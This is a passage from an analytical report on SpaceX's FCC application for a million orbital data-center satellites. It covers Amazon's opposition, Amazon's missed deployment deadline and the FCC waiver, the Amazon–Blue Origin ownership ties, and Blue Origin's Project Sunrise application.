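SpaceX filed its formal answer five days after Carr's post. By then, Via Satellite reported, the FCC had received nearly 1,500 comments on the application, many from members of the public. SpaceX was polite to NASA and to astronomers, and promised the astronomers that it would try to make the satellites too faint for most people to see without a telescope. It was much harsher towards its competitors, whom it accused of "fearmongering" and often lumped together as "Amazon/Blue Origin".

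Despite the difference in tone, NASA and Amazon had both raised collisions, the disposal of old satellites and the effect on launches. NASA had said it needed the system's orbits and deployment schedule before it could plan around them. Amazon lacked the same information, though it had drawn more drastic conclusions than NASA. SpaceX called NASA's requests reasonable and promised to share detailed schedules with it.

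SpaceX also cited Carr's post in a footnote as evidence that Amazon had "failed even its most basic deployment requirements", although the deadline was still more than four months away. Elsewhere it said Amazon had launched only 180 satellites, the figure from Amazon's January filing, but the number had since passed 200.

SpaceX complained that Amazon contradicted itself by calling the application both anticompetitive and speculative, with little chance of leading to a working system. Amazon had made these arguments in the alternative, so the complaint refutes neither. To refute one, SpaceX had to show either that it had a real plan or that a real system would leave room for others. It put most of its effort into the second point.

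SpaceX wrote that it "never claimed exclusive access over specific orbital shells or priority over future systems". Other companies can quote this promise if SpaceX ever tells them to keep away from its altitudes. But it does not settle who has to move when two satellites are about to pass too close, which was nearer to Amazon's worry about a "gatekeeper".

SpaceX also accused Amazon of wanting exclusive orbits itself. In earlier cases, Amazon had asked the FCC to keep Starlink satellites at or below 580 km, out of the altitudes Amazon planned to use. The criticism is fair, and it makes Amazon look less like a neutral defender of open orbits. But the earlier requests also suggest that Amazon really believed two large systems at the same altitude are a problem, since it had said so years before the data center dispute.

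SpaceX's best evidence was its experience operating more than 10,000 satellites, only one of which it said was dead in orbit. Its satellites had operated for a combined total of more than 20,000 years, and it published their predicted positions about once an hour. It had launched all those satellites, and more than 1,000 for customers, without any serious shortage of safe launch times, and had moved some of its own satellites out of the way for Amazon's launches.

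No other company has a record like this, but it comes from a system about 1% of the size of the new one. A million satellites would build up 20,000 satellite-years in about a week, so a fault that had happened only once in Starlink's history could happen every week. The count of dead satellites is also less reassuring than it sounds, because failed satellites soon fall out of Starlink's low orbits and are no longer counted. At 1,000 km, where SpaceX's sample layout would put about half of the new satellites, failed satellites would stay in orbit and accumulate.

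SpaceX said it would begin with "a significantly smaller number of satellites and re-entries than the maximum authorized". It would measure how satellites burning up affect the atmosphere, compare the results with its models and make changes before it expanded. It would also release new satellites at low altitude first, so that any with a common defect would fail there rather than higher up.

Deploying the system in phases is sensible, and it partly addresses the concern that the FCC was being asked to approve a million satellites without enough information. But SpaceX did not say how many satellites the first phase would include, how long it would last or what result would make the company stop. Because SpaceX asked for permission for the whole system at once, it would have judged for itself whether the first phase had gone well. The FCC could have made the phased approach a condition of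 approval, setting the number of satellites in the first phase and requiring a review before each expansion.

### The sample layout and the 0.005% claim

SpaceX included a table of orbits, which it called representative. The satellites fall into four groups, two in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator and two in sun-synchronous orbits.

| Group | Altitude (km) | Tilt (degrees) | Shells | Planes per shell | Satellites per plane | Satellites |
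|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 686–718 | 29.32–30.5 | 25 | 30 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 2 | 707–744 | 97.13–98.22 | 22 | 1 | 11,131 | 244,882 |
| 3 | 946–978 | 29.36–30.5 | 25 | 30 | 333 | 249,750 |
| 4 | 967–1,002 | 99.36–99.45 | 22 | 1 | 11,539 | 253,858 |
| Total | | | | | | 998,240 |

The shells in this table are much thinner than the 50 km bands in the application. Each group is a stack of 22 or 25 shells, which would be 1 to 2 km apart if SpaceX spaced them evenly. In the sun-synchronous groups, each shell is a single ring of satellites. SpaceX said that limiting the number of planes would leave gaps for rockets to pass through.

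SpaceX then claimed that Amazon had failed to do "even basic math". SpaceX calculated that its system would take up only 0.005% of the space between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km. According to a footnote, it drew a ring-shaped tube 1 km across around each orbital plane, added up the volume of the tubes and compared it with the volume of the whole region.

The calculation is correct. The table has 1,544 planes: 750 in each of the tilted groups and 22 in each of the sun-synchronous ones. An orbit at these altitudes is between 44,000 and 46,500 km long, and a tube 1 km across has a cross-section of 0.785 square km, so each tube has a volume of about 35,000 or 36,000 cubic km. The tubes total about 55 million cubic km, which is 0.005% of the 1.1 trillion cubic km between altitudes of 500 and 2,000 km.

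However, the 0.005% result does not depend on the number of satellites, because a tube has the same volume whether it contains one satellite or 11,539. If SpaceX put ten times as many satellites into every plane, the system would have nearly ten million satellites and still take up 0.005%. The 44 sun-synchronous rings contain half of the satellites but make up less than 3% of the volume SpaceX counted.

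Comparing the tubes with the whole region also makes their share look small. Within the 115 km of altitude that the sample layout uses, they fill about 0.07% of the space, which is still small but roughly 15 times the share SpaceX gave. If volume were a good guide to capacity, SpaceX's share would imply room for 20,000 systems of this size, or about 20 billion satellites. SpaceX said only that there would be room for "multiple" systems like its own.

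The share of volume that satellites occupy is a poor measure of safety because satellites move. At 700 km they travel at about 7.5 km per second, so each one passes through a lot of space in a day. How often satellites come close to one another depends on how many share a band of altitude, how fast they move relative to each other and how long they stay there.

Group 1's 249,750 satellites would share a band 32 km thick, with about one satellite for every 80,000 cubic km. If another company's satellite flew in the same band at 10 km per second relative to SpaceX's, it would sweep through about 2.7 million cubic km within 1 km of its path each day. By this rough calculation, it would come within 1 km of a SpaceX satellite roughly 30 times a day.

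This estimate is crude because it treats the satellites as randomly scattered. SpaceX's satellites would fly in orderly rings, and another operator could avoid many of the encounters by choosing a suitable orbit. Most passes at 1 km would not need a maneuver if both operators knew their satellites' positions precisely. A satellite well above or below the band would have no such encounters. Still, SpaceX could have answered Amazon's prediction of near-constant maneuvers with an estimate of this kind, and it did not offer one.

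### What SpaceX left unanswered

SpaceX responded best on radio interference, repeating that the radios would be only a backup. It also partly described its orbits, but did not commit to the layout in the table.

SpaceX mostly promised to do the work on collisions and disposal later. It said it would do detailed analyses once "the satellite design matures and operational altitudes are selected". More than six weeks after asking for a license, it had not decided on the design or the altitudes, which supports Amazon's description of the application as a placeholder. SpaceX also objected that its competitors had assumed unreasonable orbits and failure rates, but it had left them to guess. It still did not disclose the satellites' size or weight, name the orbits where it would leave old satellites or give a launch schedule.

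SpaceX also did not respond to Amazon's legal case for dismissal. It did not mention the rule on incomplete applications or the two precedents Amazon cited. It may have seen no need to, since the Space Bureau had already accepted the application for filing and the chairman had made his view clear.

SpaceX's argument was stronger on the processing round. According to SpaceX, Amazon was the only competitor that opposed SpaceX's request to skip the round. Yet in February the FCC had waived the same procedure for some of the frequencies in Amazon's second-generation system, though Amazon hadn't asked it to. Unlike Amazon, SpaceX had offered to use its frequencies without any protection from interference.

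The precedent does not help SpaceX with its other request, to be exempt from deployment deadlines. The FCC gave Amazon's second-generation system the usual deadlines, with half of the satellites due by 10 February 2032 and all of them by 10 February 2035. SpaceX could have proposed looser deadlines, but its only argument was that "rigid milestones would stifle iteration" while demand for AI was surging.

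SpaceX had called Amazon's petition baseless. But it soon asked the FCC to apply Amazon's arguments to Blue Origin's application for its own data centers too, as Payload's *SpaceX v. Amazon Heats Up at the FCC* reported.

### Amazon's request for more time

The deadline Carr had mentioned came from the license the FCC granted in July 2020 for Amazon's first internet satellites. Amazon had to have 1,616 of them working by 30 July 2026 and all 3,232 by 30 July 2029. If it missed the first date, the rules would cap its license at the number of satellites then in operation, so it could lose the right to launch most of its system.

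On 30 January 2026, the day SpaceX applied for its million satellites, Amazon asked the FCC to give it two more years to reach the halfway point of 1,616 satellites or, failing that, to waive the requirement. Amazon had launched 180 satellites and expected to have about 700 up by the end of July, according to the FCC's *Kuiper Systems LLC Application for Extension or Waiver of the Milestone Deadline* (2026). That would leave it 916 short, which is where Carr's "roughly 1,000" came from.

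Amazon blamed a shortage of rockets. It said bad weather, technical faults and the priority given to government launches had held up its missions, and that the delays had also set back its prototypes, which in turn delayed the design of the final satellites. It had spent more than $10 billion on the system and could build 30 satellites a week. At that rate it could build 1,616 satellites in just over a year, so by this stage the bottleneck was probably the rockets, as Amazon said. But Amazon had chosen those rockets, several of which had never flown when it booked them.

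SpaceX objected to Amazon's request. According to the FCC, SpaceX was willing to let Amazon keep launching after the deadline, but wanted the late satellites moved into a new processing round, where they would rank behind systems already approved. The Next Web's *FCC gives Amazon Leo more time on satellite deployment* reported instead that SpaceX opposed any relief. SpaceX argued that other operators plan on the assumption that a company that misses its deadline will be held to a smaller system, and that extra satellites would cause extra interference. It cited an earlier FCC decision about a company called Teledesic. Amazon replied that the Teledesic decision was about changes to a system's design, and that Amazon was changing only the timing.

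Amazon wanted the FCC to hold SpaceX to strict deadlines while it asked for relief from its own, and SpaceX wanted the reverse. SpaceX was more consistent, since it wanted Amazon's late satellites to have a lower claim to the spectrum and sought no such claim for its own data centers. Amazon's position is harder to defend, although the company could show the FCC a partly built system and a launch schedule.

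### The June waiver

The Space Bureau decided the case on 5 June, when Amazon had 331 satellites in orbit by the count of its launch company, United Launch Alliance (2026). It did not grant the extension, but it waived the cap, so Amazon could keep launching after 30 July. The FCC attached three main terms:

- Satellites that Amazon deployed after 30 July would temporarily lose their place in the order of spectrum priority. They would get it back when Amazon had half the system working, or on 30 March 2028 at the latest. Amazon could bring that date forward to 30 October 2027 by certifying that it had built enough satellites to reach the halfway point and booked their launches.
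- Amazon would forfeit its surety bond if it missed the July deadline.
- The final deadline of 30 July 2029 would stand.

Amazon's penalty was light. A bond of this kind is worth at most $5 million, or 0.05% of what Amazon had spent. Losing the priority that came with its earlier place in the queue is more of a nuisance, because Amazon's newer satellites have to work around other companies' systems. But that restriction ends in 2028 whatever Amazon does. The FCC rejected SpaceX's argument about interference but thought its own solution met SpaceX's objections, and the solution does look like a temporary version of what SpaceX had proposed.

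The Bureau was much kinder to Amazon than Carr had been in March. It said that Amazon's delays in getting launches did not raise concerns about warehousing. This weakens one of SpaceX's replies to the petition, that a company so far behind schedule was in no position to complain about warehousing. The Bureau also wanted a competitor for SpaceX, which was then the only company selling internet service from low Earth orbit to American consumers.

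The case also bears on SpaceX's request to have no deadlines. Because Amazon had a deadline, it had to give the FCC its launch schedule, its spending and an explanation, all of which rivals could challenge. The FCC could then set terms. If SpaceX had received a license without deadlines and fallen years behind, it would not have had to account for the delay in this way.

Amazon missed the deadline, according to Orbital Radar's *Amazon Leo*. Broadband Communities' *Amazon Leo reaches a new milestone with latest launches* (2026) reports that Amazon had 396 satellites in orbit after a launch on 2 July. That left it 1,220 short, a larger shortfall than Carr's jibe had suggested. Amazon's own forecast in January had been far too high.

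### The launch-altitude complaint and Amazon's progress since

SpaceX also complained about the altitude of an Amazon launch on 12 February, and Amazon rejected the complaint. The rocket, a European Ariane 64, carried 32 satellites, according to Amazon.

Release altitude matters because new satellites are the most likely to fail. A higher release leaves them less far to climb, but a dead satellite then takes longer to fall back into the atmosphere and may drift down through other companies' orbits. Amazon's satellites operate at around 600 km, and later rockets released them well below that. *Success for Amazon LEO launch* (Forrester, 2026) gives about 465 km for the July mission, and *Arianespace Launches 36 more Amazon Leo Satellites on Ariane 6's 10th Flight* (Krishnan, 2026) gives roughly 460 km for one in November. Much of Starlink flies between those altitudes and 600 km, so Amazon's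 satellites have to climb through it.

That makes the dispute a smaller version of the one over the data centers, with the roles reversed. SpaceX, the established operator, was worried about a newcomer's satellites crossing its orbits, while Amazon had feared in its petition that every operator would have to cross SpaceX's. If a launch of 32 satellites can start an argument between two companies that know each other well, coordinating around a million satellites will take more than the goodwill SpaceX promised.

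In November, a Vulcan rocket failed and destroyed 40 of Amazon's satellites, Popa (2026) reported in *‘Today, we did not meet that standard’*. It was the rocket's first flight after a break, according to Aviation Week's *Vulcan Rocket Fails During Return To Flight Carrying Amazon Satellites*. Amazon had already temporarily lost the use of Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket when one exploded in a ground test in the spring and damaged Blue Origin's only launch pad.

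*Arianespace Mission Takes Amazon Leo to More than 400 Satellites* (Jewett, 2026) reports that an Ariane rocket added 36 satellites on 24 November, bringing Amazon's total in orbit to more than 400. Adding this launch to the July figure gives at most 432, about 13% of the system. To finish by July 2029, Amazon would have to add about 2,800 more in 32 months, or nearly 90 a month. Between January and November 2026 it added about 25 a month.

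On 3 December, Amazon (2026) announced a contract for 120 more New Glenn flights, but they will hardly help Amazon meet its final deadline, because they do not start until 2029 and are for later generations of satellites. If Amazon misses that deadline too, the June waiver will not protect it, and its license will shrink to the satellites working on that day.

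## What connects Amazon and Blue Origin

Amazon and Blue Origin do not have the same parent company. Jeff Bezos owns nearly all of Blue Origin but less than a tenth of Amazon, a public company with its own board. Amazon is one of Blue Origin's biggest customers and also became a shareholder in December 2026. In its March filing, SpaceX called Blue Origin Amazon's "sister company", a term that normally describes companies with the same parent, and wrote of "Amazon/Blue Origin" as if they were one party.

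SpaceX's combined label, "Amazon/Blue Origin," obscured which company had made which argument. SpaceX accused the pair of making naive claims about launches, but its example, the "wall" of satellites, came from Amazon's petition alone. Elsewhere in the same filing, SpaceX distinguished between the two companies, contrasting Blue Origin's view that several operators can share low Earth orbit with Amazon's earlier attempts to keep others away from its altitudes.

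### Who owns and runs each company

According to Amazon's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders & Proxy Statement* (2026), Bezos held about 950 million shares, or 8.8% of the company, on 24 February 2026, ten days before the petition. These included 68 million shares that he could vote but not sell, and without them his stake was 8.2%. He was the largest shareholder, ahead of the fund managers Vanguard (7.2%) and BlackRock (5.9%). Amazon has only one class of shares, with one vote each, so Bezos had none of the special shares with extra votes that some founders use to keep control of their companies.

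Bezos was Amazon's chief executive until July 2021, when Andy Jassy took over, and has been its executive chair since. Of the 11 directors standing for election in May 2026, the board considered all but Bezos and Jassy independent. Bezos sits on none of the board's committees, and no other director's biography mentions a post at Blue Origin. Patricia Stonesifer, one of the independent directors, was interim chief executive of *The Washington Post*, which Bezos owns, from June 2023 to January 2024.

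In the proxy statement, Amazon's board defended Bezos's role by writing that it allowed him "to continue to guide management". That falls short of control, but it gives him more influence than an ordinary shareholder with 8.8% would have.

Blue Origin is a private company that Bezos paid for himself for 26 years before seeking outside investors, according to *Bezos opens Blue Origin to outside investors at last* (Popa, 2026). On 7 December 2026, it announced that it had raised more than $10 billion at a valuation above $140 billion. The investors included Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI (GeekRadar, *Blue Origin raises over $10 billion*, 2026). Bezos contributed $2 billion, according to Seattle Flow's *Blue Origin raises over $10B in first outside funding round*, so the outside investors together bought only about 6% of the company. Unless employees hold a lot of shares, Bezos still owns more than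 90%.

Amazon is therefore not Blue Origin's parent company, though some reports have called it that. Even if Amazon had supplied all the outside money, it would own only about 6% of Blue Origin. Broadband Breakfast's *Blue Origin Submits Satellite Application for Space-Based Data Centers* (2026) wrongly states that Bezos owns both Blue Origin and Amazon Leo. Amazon Leo belongs to Amazon, which is mostly owned by shareholders other than Bezos.

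Bezos has a conflict of interest whenever Amazon and Blue Origin do business with each other, because he owns a much larger share of Blue Origin. If Amazon overpays Blue Origin by a dollar, he loses about eight cents as an Amazon shareholder and gains nearly the whole dollar as the owner of Blue Origin.

### The launch contracts of 2022 and the lawsuit

In 2022, Amazon announced agreements for up to 83 launches of its internet satellites. It divided them among Blue Origin, the European company Arianespace and United Launch Alliance (ULA), and gave none to SpaceX, the leading launch company, as Fortune (2023) reported. Amazon expected to pay Blue Origin and a third party it did not name about $7.4 billion by 2028, including about $2.7 billion to Blue Origin. The third party was probably ULA. Blue Origin makes the engines for ULA's Vulcan rocket, so it also stood to earn money from Amazon's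 launches on Vulcan.

Between the start of 2025 and April 2026, Amazon paid Blue Origin an estimated $1.8 billion under these agreements, two-thirds of the expected total. New Glenn, Blue Origin's large rocket, had barely begun flying at the time, but launch customers usually pay in instalments long before a flight, so the payments are not suspicious in themselves.

The Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund, an Amazon shareholder, sued the board over the contracts in August 2023. According to SpaceNews, the fund alleged that the directors had "acted in bad faith" and that the board and one of its committees had spent "barely an hour" on the Blue Origin and ULA contracts before approving them in March 2022. The fund argued that Bezos had a glaring conflict of interest and that the directors should have looked harder at SpaceX. In December 2023, Amazon announced that it would also buy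 launches from SpaceX. Ten days later, it asked the court to dismiss the case.

The deciding issue was whether the fund was allowed to sue. It had brought a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. Delaware law requires the shareholder to ask the board to sue first, unless the shareholder can show that asking would be futile, for example because most of the directors could not judge the matter impartially.

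The fund tried to show this by arguing that Bezos was a "superstar CEO" and that the court should consider his influence over the other directors. The idea came from a 2024 ruling in which a Delaware judge struck down Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. The judge in the Amazon case rejected the comparison, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bezos-Musk Space Rivalry Dispute Goes to Delaware Supreme Court*. He dismissed the suit in February 2025 because the fund had given no good reason to doubt the board's impartiality, as Bloomberg Government's *Bezos-Musk Space Feud Case Lands at Delaware Supreme Court* reported.

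*Del. Justices Reject Bid To Revive Amazon-Blue Origin Suit* (Perera, 2025) reports that Delaware's Supreme Court refused to revive the case that November. In *Cleveland Bakers & Teamsters Pension Fund v. Bezos, et al*, Ross Aronstam & Moritz, the law firm that defended Amazon, describes the decision as a summary affirmance, meaning that the court upheld the ruling without a full opinion. Amazon won on the question of who could bring the case. The courts did not rule that the contracts were a good deal or that an hour was long enough to review them.

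Shareholders raised the conflict again in 2026. The investment fund of the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, proposed that Amazon require its chair to be independent, which would have removed Bezos from the post. The fund cited the Blue Origin contracts and Amazon's dealings with *The Washington Post*. The board recommended voting against the proposal, saying that committees of independent directors already handled such conflicts.

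Amazon's Audit Committee reviews any transaction above $120,000 in which a director or major shareholder has a significant interest. Amazon has disclosed that it has no written policy for these reviews and relies on the committee's "business judgment". This process is rather informal for contracts worth billions of dollars with Blue Origin, the chair's own company.

### The deals of December 2026

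On 3 December, Amazon announced a contract for 120 more New Glenn flights, which tied the two companies much more closely together. It covers 50 flights on the existing version of the rocket and 70 on a larger one that has never flown. Amazon had already booked 24 flights for its first-generation satellites, so it now has 144 on order. The agreement also includes launch and manufacturing facilities dedicated to Amazon's satellites.

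The companies did not disclose the price. It could exceed $10 billion, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Breaks Its Own Record With Largest Launch Contract In History* (2026), which summarizes a report by Ars Technica. At $10 billion, each flight would cost about $83 million. The deal makes Blue Origin Amazon's leading launch provider, although Amazon still uses Blue Origin's competitors, including SpaceX.

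Blue Origin announced its funding round four days later, with Amazon among the investors. A large order from Amazon probably helped Blue Origin justify its valuation to the other investors, and Amazon now gains a little if that valuation rises. Both the contract and the investment fit Amazon's own definition of transactions for the Audit Committee to review. Amazon also has good commercial reasons for both. It needs thousands of satellites launched, its main competitor in satellite internet owns the world's busiest rockets, and Blue Origin needs money to fly more often.

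### Dave Limp

Dave Limp, Blue Origin's chief executive, ran Amazon's devices business until 2023. That business included the satellite project now called Amazon Leo, so he was responsible for the project when Amazon ordered its New Glenn launches from Blue Origin in 2022.

Limp's career explains why SpaceX might see Amazon and Blue Origin as allies. He knows Amazon's satellite plans and many of the people behind them, so he could easily arrange a private conversation. But his career does not show that he had any part in Amazon's petition. Executives often move between a supplier and its customer, and Limp moved more than two years before the dispute over orbital data centers.

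### The New Glenn explosion of 28 May

New Glenn exploded on its launch pad in Florida on 28 May 2026 during a static-fire test, in which the engines fire while the rocket is held down. Tech Times reported in *Blue Origin Targets New Glenn Return in 2026* (2026) that the explosion destroyed the rocket and damaged the only pad from which New Glenn could fly. New Glenn had last launched on 19 April.

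Blue Origin at first expected to fly again by the end of the year. On 30 June, while engineers were still investigating the explosion, Limp presented a plan for resuming work at a redesigned pad, according to Spaceflight Now's *Blue Origin outlines return to flight logistics for its New Glenn rockets* (2026). *Blue Origin's New Glenn launch delay will continue into 2027* (Washenko, 2026) reported that repairs went slowly. By November the company was aiming to fly in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Blue Origin Targets January 2027 for Next New Glenn Flight, Reuters Reports* (2026). On 4 December it announced a successful upper-stage test at a NASA site in Mississippi and said that 11 more upper stages were in production, so rebuilding the pad seems to be a bigger problem than building rockets.

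Amazon therefore lost New Glenn for at least seven months. New Glenn can carry more Amazon Leo satellites per flight than any other rocket the company uses, so the loss made it harder for Amazon to catch up. Amazon named the explosion as one reason for its slow progress, according to Particle.news' *FCC Waives Amazon Leo Interim Deployment Deadline and Imposes Temporary Spectrum Penalty*. But Amazon had already forecast a large shortfall in January, so the explosion was not the main reason it missed its July deadline.

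The explosion also delayed Blue Origin's satellite plans, which depend on the same rocket. Once New Glenn flies again, those satellites will compete with Amazon's for launches. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses American launches, allows up to 12 New Glenn launches a year and is considering a proposal for 50. At 12 a year, Amazon's new order would take ten years even if Blue Origin launched nothing for anyone else. The dedicated facilities in the December contract, which include a new pad for the larger rocket, should ease this problem if the FAA agrees to more launches.

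Blue Origin has also sold a New Glenn flight to Google, which plans to launch two test satellites in 2029 for Project Suncatcher, its own plan for AI computing in space. Blue Origin is evidently willing to launch a competitor's satellites, as SpaceX does with some of Amazon's.

### Where the two companies compete

Amazon and Blue Origin are also rivals. Blue Origin is planning TeraWave, a satellite network for businesses, data centers and governments, which would also carry data from Project Sunrise. Amazon Leo sells internet access to households, but Amazon wants some of the same large customers as TeraWave. In its December announcement, Amazon said its second generation of satellites would help it serve companies and governments "looking to move large amounts of data across the network".

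Amazon's satellite network and Blue Origin's TeraWave overlap only partly. Amazon's customers for its first-generation network include the airline JetBlue, Australia's national broadband network and the telephone company Kazakhtelecom. They mainly want to connect passengers and households, which is not TeraWave's purpose. The two networks would compete most directly for customers such as banks that want to link their offices or governments that want a backup for their undersea cables.

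Amazon has now invested in this competitor. Blue Origin said it would use the new money to launch New Glenn more often and to support TeraWave and Project Sunrise, but it did not say how much each would get. Amazon may have accepted the risk of strengthening TeraWave because it badly needs New Glenn. The investment is still odd, because some of Amazon's money may help TeraWave take customers from Amazon Leo, and Bezos would keep over 90% of any profit TeraWave made for its shareholders.

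### What Amazon thinks of computing in orbit

Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business AWS, said in February 2026 that orbital data centers were "just not economical" and called the cost of sending equipment into space "massive", according to Broadband Breakfast. Bill Ray, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, came to the same conclusion because of launch costs and the difficulty of cooling.

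Bezos is more optimistic. At a technology conference in Turin in October 2025, he predicted that data centers in space would become cheaper than those on the ground within a couple of decades. He and Garman may not disagree, since Garman was talking about launch costs today and Bezos about the 2040s. But Blue Origin applied for its own orbital data centers, Project Sunrise, about a month after Garman's remark, and an opponent of the project could quote the head of the world's largest cloud company against it.

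Amazon's space plans are mostly for communications. The 120 flights it ordered in December are for internet satellites and satellites that connect directly to mobile phones. AWS has tried computing in orbit on a small scale. In 2022 it tested its software on a satellite and a small computer aboard the International Space Station, mainly to sort images before sending them to the ground. This saves transmission time, but it takes far less computing power than running large AI models.

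AWS is still expanding on the ground. In April, Amazon described new cooling systems, investments in nuclear power and a plan to bring recycled water to more than 120 of its American data centers by 2030. These measures respond to the same shortages of power and water that SpaceX and Blue Origin give as reasons for moving into orbit. Cheap orbital data centers could take business from AWS, but since December Amazon has also had a small interest in their success through its stake in Blue Origin.

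### Whether the FCC would treat them as affiliates

The Communications Act, the US law that created the FCC, has a more exact term than "sister company". It defines two companies as affiliates if one owns or controls the other, or if both are under common ownership or control. To "own" a company here means to hold more than 10% of its equity.

Bezos owns 8.8% of Amazon, just below that threshold. Amazon's stake in Blue Origin must also be below it, since all the outside investors together bought only about 6%. So the companies are not affiliates through ownership, although they would become affiliates if Bezos bought a modest number of Amazon shares.

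The remaining question is control, which is harder to measure. The FCC can find that someone controls a company in practice without owning most of it. It considers factors such as who can appoint most of the board, who hires and fires the senior executives and who takes part in important decisions. Bezos clearly controls Blue Origin. At Amazon, he has one of the 11 votes on a board that all the shareholders elect every year, and Jassy runs the business. Bezos's authority as founder and his role in guiding management count toward control. In Delaware, the pension fund made a similar argument about his influence and lost, though under a different body of law.

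The FCC would therefore probably not treat the companies as affiliates on these facts, and doing so would make little difference to Amazon's petition. Companies often oppose a competitor's application while seeking approval for their own. SpaceX, for example, objected to Amazon's request for more time while its own data center application was pending. The FCC would have had to decide whether SpaceX's application was complete no matter who had pointed out the gaps.

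### Whether they coordinated

There is a plausible case for suspicion. Bezos stood to gain if the FCC sent SpaceX's application back, because Blue Origin was about to file its own and was far behind in launching satellites. Blue Origin applied to launch 51,600 satellites thirteen days after Amazon filed its petition. That is very little time to prepare such an application, so Blue Origin had almost certainly begun before the petition, and Bezos, as its owner, very likely knew. The dismissal Amazon asked for would mainly have delayed SpaceX, which is what a rival with a later start would want.

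Amazon would probably have objected to SpaceX's orbital data centers even if Blue Origin did not exist. Amazon Leo competes with Starlink, its satellites fly at altitudes that SpaceX wanted to use, and AWS sells the kind of computing that SpaceX proposed to offer from orbit.

The filing date is also weak evidence that Amazon and Blue Origin coordinated. Both wrote to the FCC on 6 March, but that was the deadline for everyone, and Viasat and the American Astronomical Society filed the same day. Amazon also asked the FCC to refuse SpaceX's application, while Blue Origin asked only for a license condition. A skeptic could reply that allies sometimes divide the work, with one making the harsh demand and the other sounding reasonable.

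The content of Amazon's petition is better evidence against a joint plan. Amazon attacked SpaceX for trying to avoid the usual deployment deadlines, and Blue Origin then asked for the same relief, along with a waiver of the processing round. Blue Origin's application also used the "up to" wording and lacked an international filing, two things Amazon had criticized in SpaceX's application. If the companies had planned their filings together, Amazon could easily have left out the arguments that would hurt Blue Origin most and concentrated on the size of SpaceX's system, which was about 19 times as large as Blue Origin's.

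No direct evidence of coordination has emerged, and SpaceX offered none when it used the label "sister company." A private conversation remains possible, and Amazon's published safeguards would not necessarily prevent one. The Audit Committee reviews transactions between the companies, such as launch contracts, but a petition to the FCC is not a transaction. Amazon could have addressed the suspicion by stating whether Bezos had any part in the decision to file.

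Amazon and Blue Origin share a founder, but the evidence fits separate interests better than a joint campaign. However, Amazon's situation has changed since March. If it now opposes another company's orbital data centers at the FCC, it will do so as a shareholder in a competitor of that company.

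## Blue Origin's Project Sunrise application and the comments on it

On 19 March 2026 Blue Origin asked the FCC for permission to run up to 51,600 satellites as data centers, about three and a half times as many satellites as were then working in orbit. The file number, SAT-LOA-20260310-00118, includes the date 10 March, which is probably when Blue Origin opened the file in the FCC's online system, four days after Amazon's petition. In 13 pages of main text and a technical annex, Blue Origin asked for much the same treatment as SpaceX, often for the same reasons.

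### The orbits

The satellites would fly in circular, sun-synchronous orbits at altitudes of 500 to 1,800 km, tilted 97 to 104 degrees to the equator. Each orbital plane would hold roughly 300 to 1,000 satellites.

In a sun-synchronous orbit, the altitude determines the tilt. The Earth bulges at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly swings a tilted orbit around the planet's axis. To keep pace with the Sun, the orbit has to swing through 360 degrees a year, or just under one degree a day. This requires a tilt of 97.4 degrees at 500 km and 103.7 degrees at 1,800 km, where the bulge has less effect.

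A sun-synchronous orbit does not guarantee constant sunlight. If it crosses the equator at noon and midnight, the satellite spends roughly a third of each orbit in the Earth's shadow. Blue Origin chose a dawn-dusk orbit, which crosses the equator at about 06:00, according to comments on the application by the American Astronomical Society (2026), the main organization of professional astronomers in the United States.

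This orbit suits computing because processors are expensive and earn money only while they run. A satellite in shadow must switch its processors off or power them from batteries, which are heavy and require extra solar panels for charging. Steady sunlight also keeps the satellite at an even temperature. The satellite can keep its solar panels facing the Sun and its radiators edge-on, so the radiators absorb little heat.

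Within Blue Origin's range, dawn-dusk satellites get steadier sunlight at higher altitudes. At 500 km, a satellite passes through Earth's shadow on about 100 days a year, around one of the solstices, for up to 23 minutes of each 95-minute orbit. Over the year, it gets sunlight about 95% of the time. Above roughly 1,400 km, a dawn-dusk satellite in Blue Origin's range never enters the shadow. But radiation is stronger at those altitudes, and a dead satellite stays in orbit far longer. Blue Origin did not say how many satellites would fly at each altitude.

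With 300 to 1,000 satellites per plane, the system would need 52 to 172 planes. Only one plane at each altitude can follow the line between day and night exactly, so Blue Origin would probably stack its planes one above another. Evenly spaced planes would be 8 to 25 km apart. Neighboring satellites in the same plane would be at least 43 km apart, compared with roughly 4 km in SpaceX's sample layout.

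### Lasers, TeraWave and the radios

Project Sunrise's data-center satellites would pass data by laser to one another and to TeraWave, another Blue Origin system that does not exist yet. TeraWave would then relay the data to the ground. Blue Origin also mentioned "other mesh backhaul networks", meaning other companies' relay satellites, but did not name any.

Blue Origin applied for TeraWave in January 2026. According to GeekWire, the network would have 5,408 satellites. Altagrove's *Blue Origin* divides these into 5,280 in low Earth orbit and 128 in medium Earth orbit, which is higher, and reports that customers could send data as fast as they receive it. If Project Sunrise and TeraWave both reached full size, there would be almost ten data-center satellites for every TeraWave satellite. TeraWave may have enough capacity for AI models that answer questions in text, because the answers contain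 very little data compared with the computing needed to produce them. Capacity would be tighter for customers moving large amounts of video or training data. Blue Origin did not say how much data it expected to send through TeraWave.

In October 2026, almost five months after New Glenn exploded on its pad, Blue Origin still planned to begin launching TeraWave in the last quarter of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Seeks FCC Authority for Orbital Data Center With Up to 1 Million Satellites* (2026). Project Sunrise has no published launch dates. Its satellites could not serve many customers on the ground until TeraWave or a similar network is working, so a commercial service before 2028 is unlikely.

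Blue Origin asked to use two parts of the Ka-band to control the satellites, 18.8 to 19.3 GHz from space to Earth and 28.6 to 29.1 GHz from Earth to space. Like SpaceX, it offered to cause no interference and to accept any it received. The satellites would have at least three kinds of antenna.

Blue Origin contradicted itself about how often it would use these radios. In its argument for the system, it promised "no planned use of radio frequency transmissions under nominal operating conditions", but in its description of the system, it requested the frequencies for "routine nominal operations" as well as for emergencies. The contradiction matters because Blue Origin based its main waiver requests on light use of the band, and because the FCC's rules let the agency return an application that contradicts itself.

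### The case for the public interest

The FCC can grant a license only if doing so serves the public interest. Blue Origin argued that demand for AI was outgrowing what companies could build on land, and that satellites could add computing power without drawing on electricity grids or water supplies. It said a shortage of computing would hold back uses of AI in medicine, farming, teaching and climate science. It also said several competing orbital systems would be better for customers than one.

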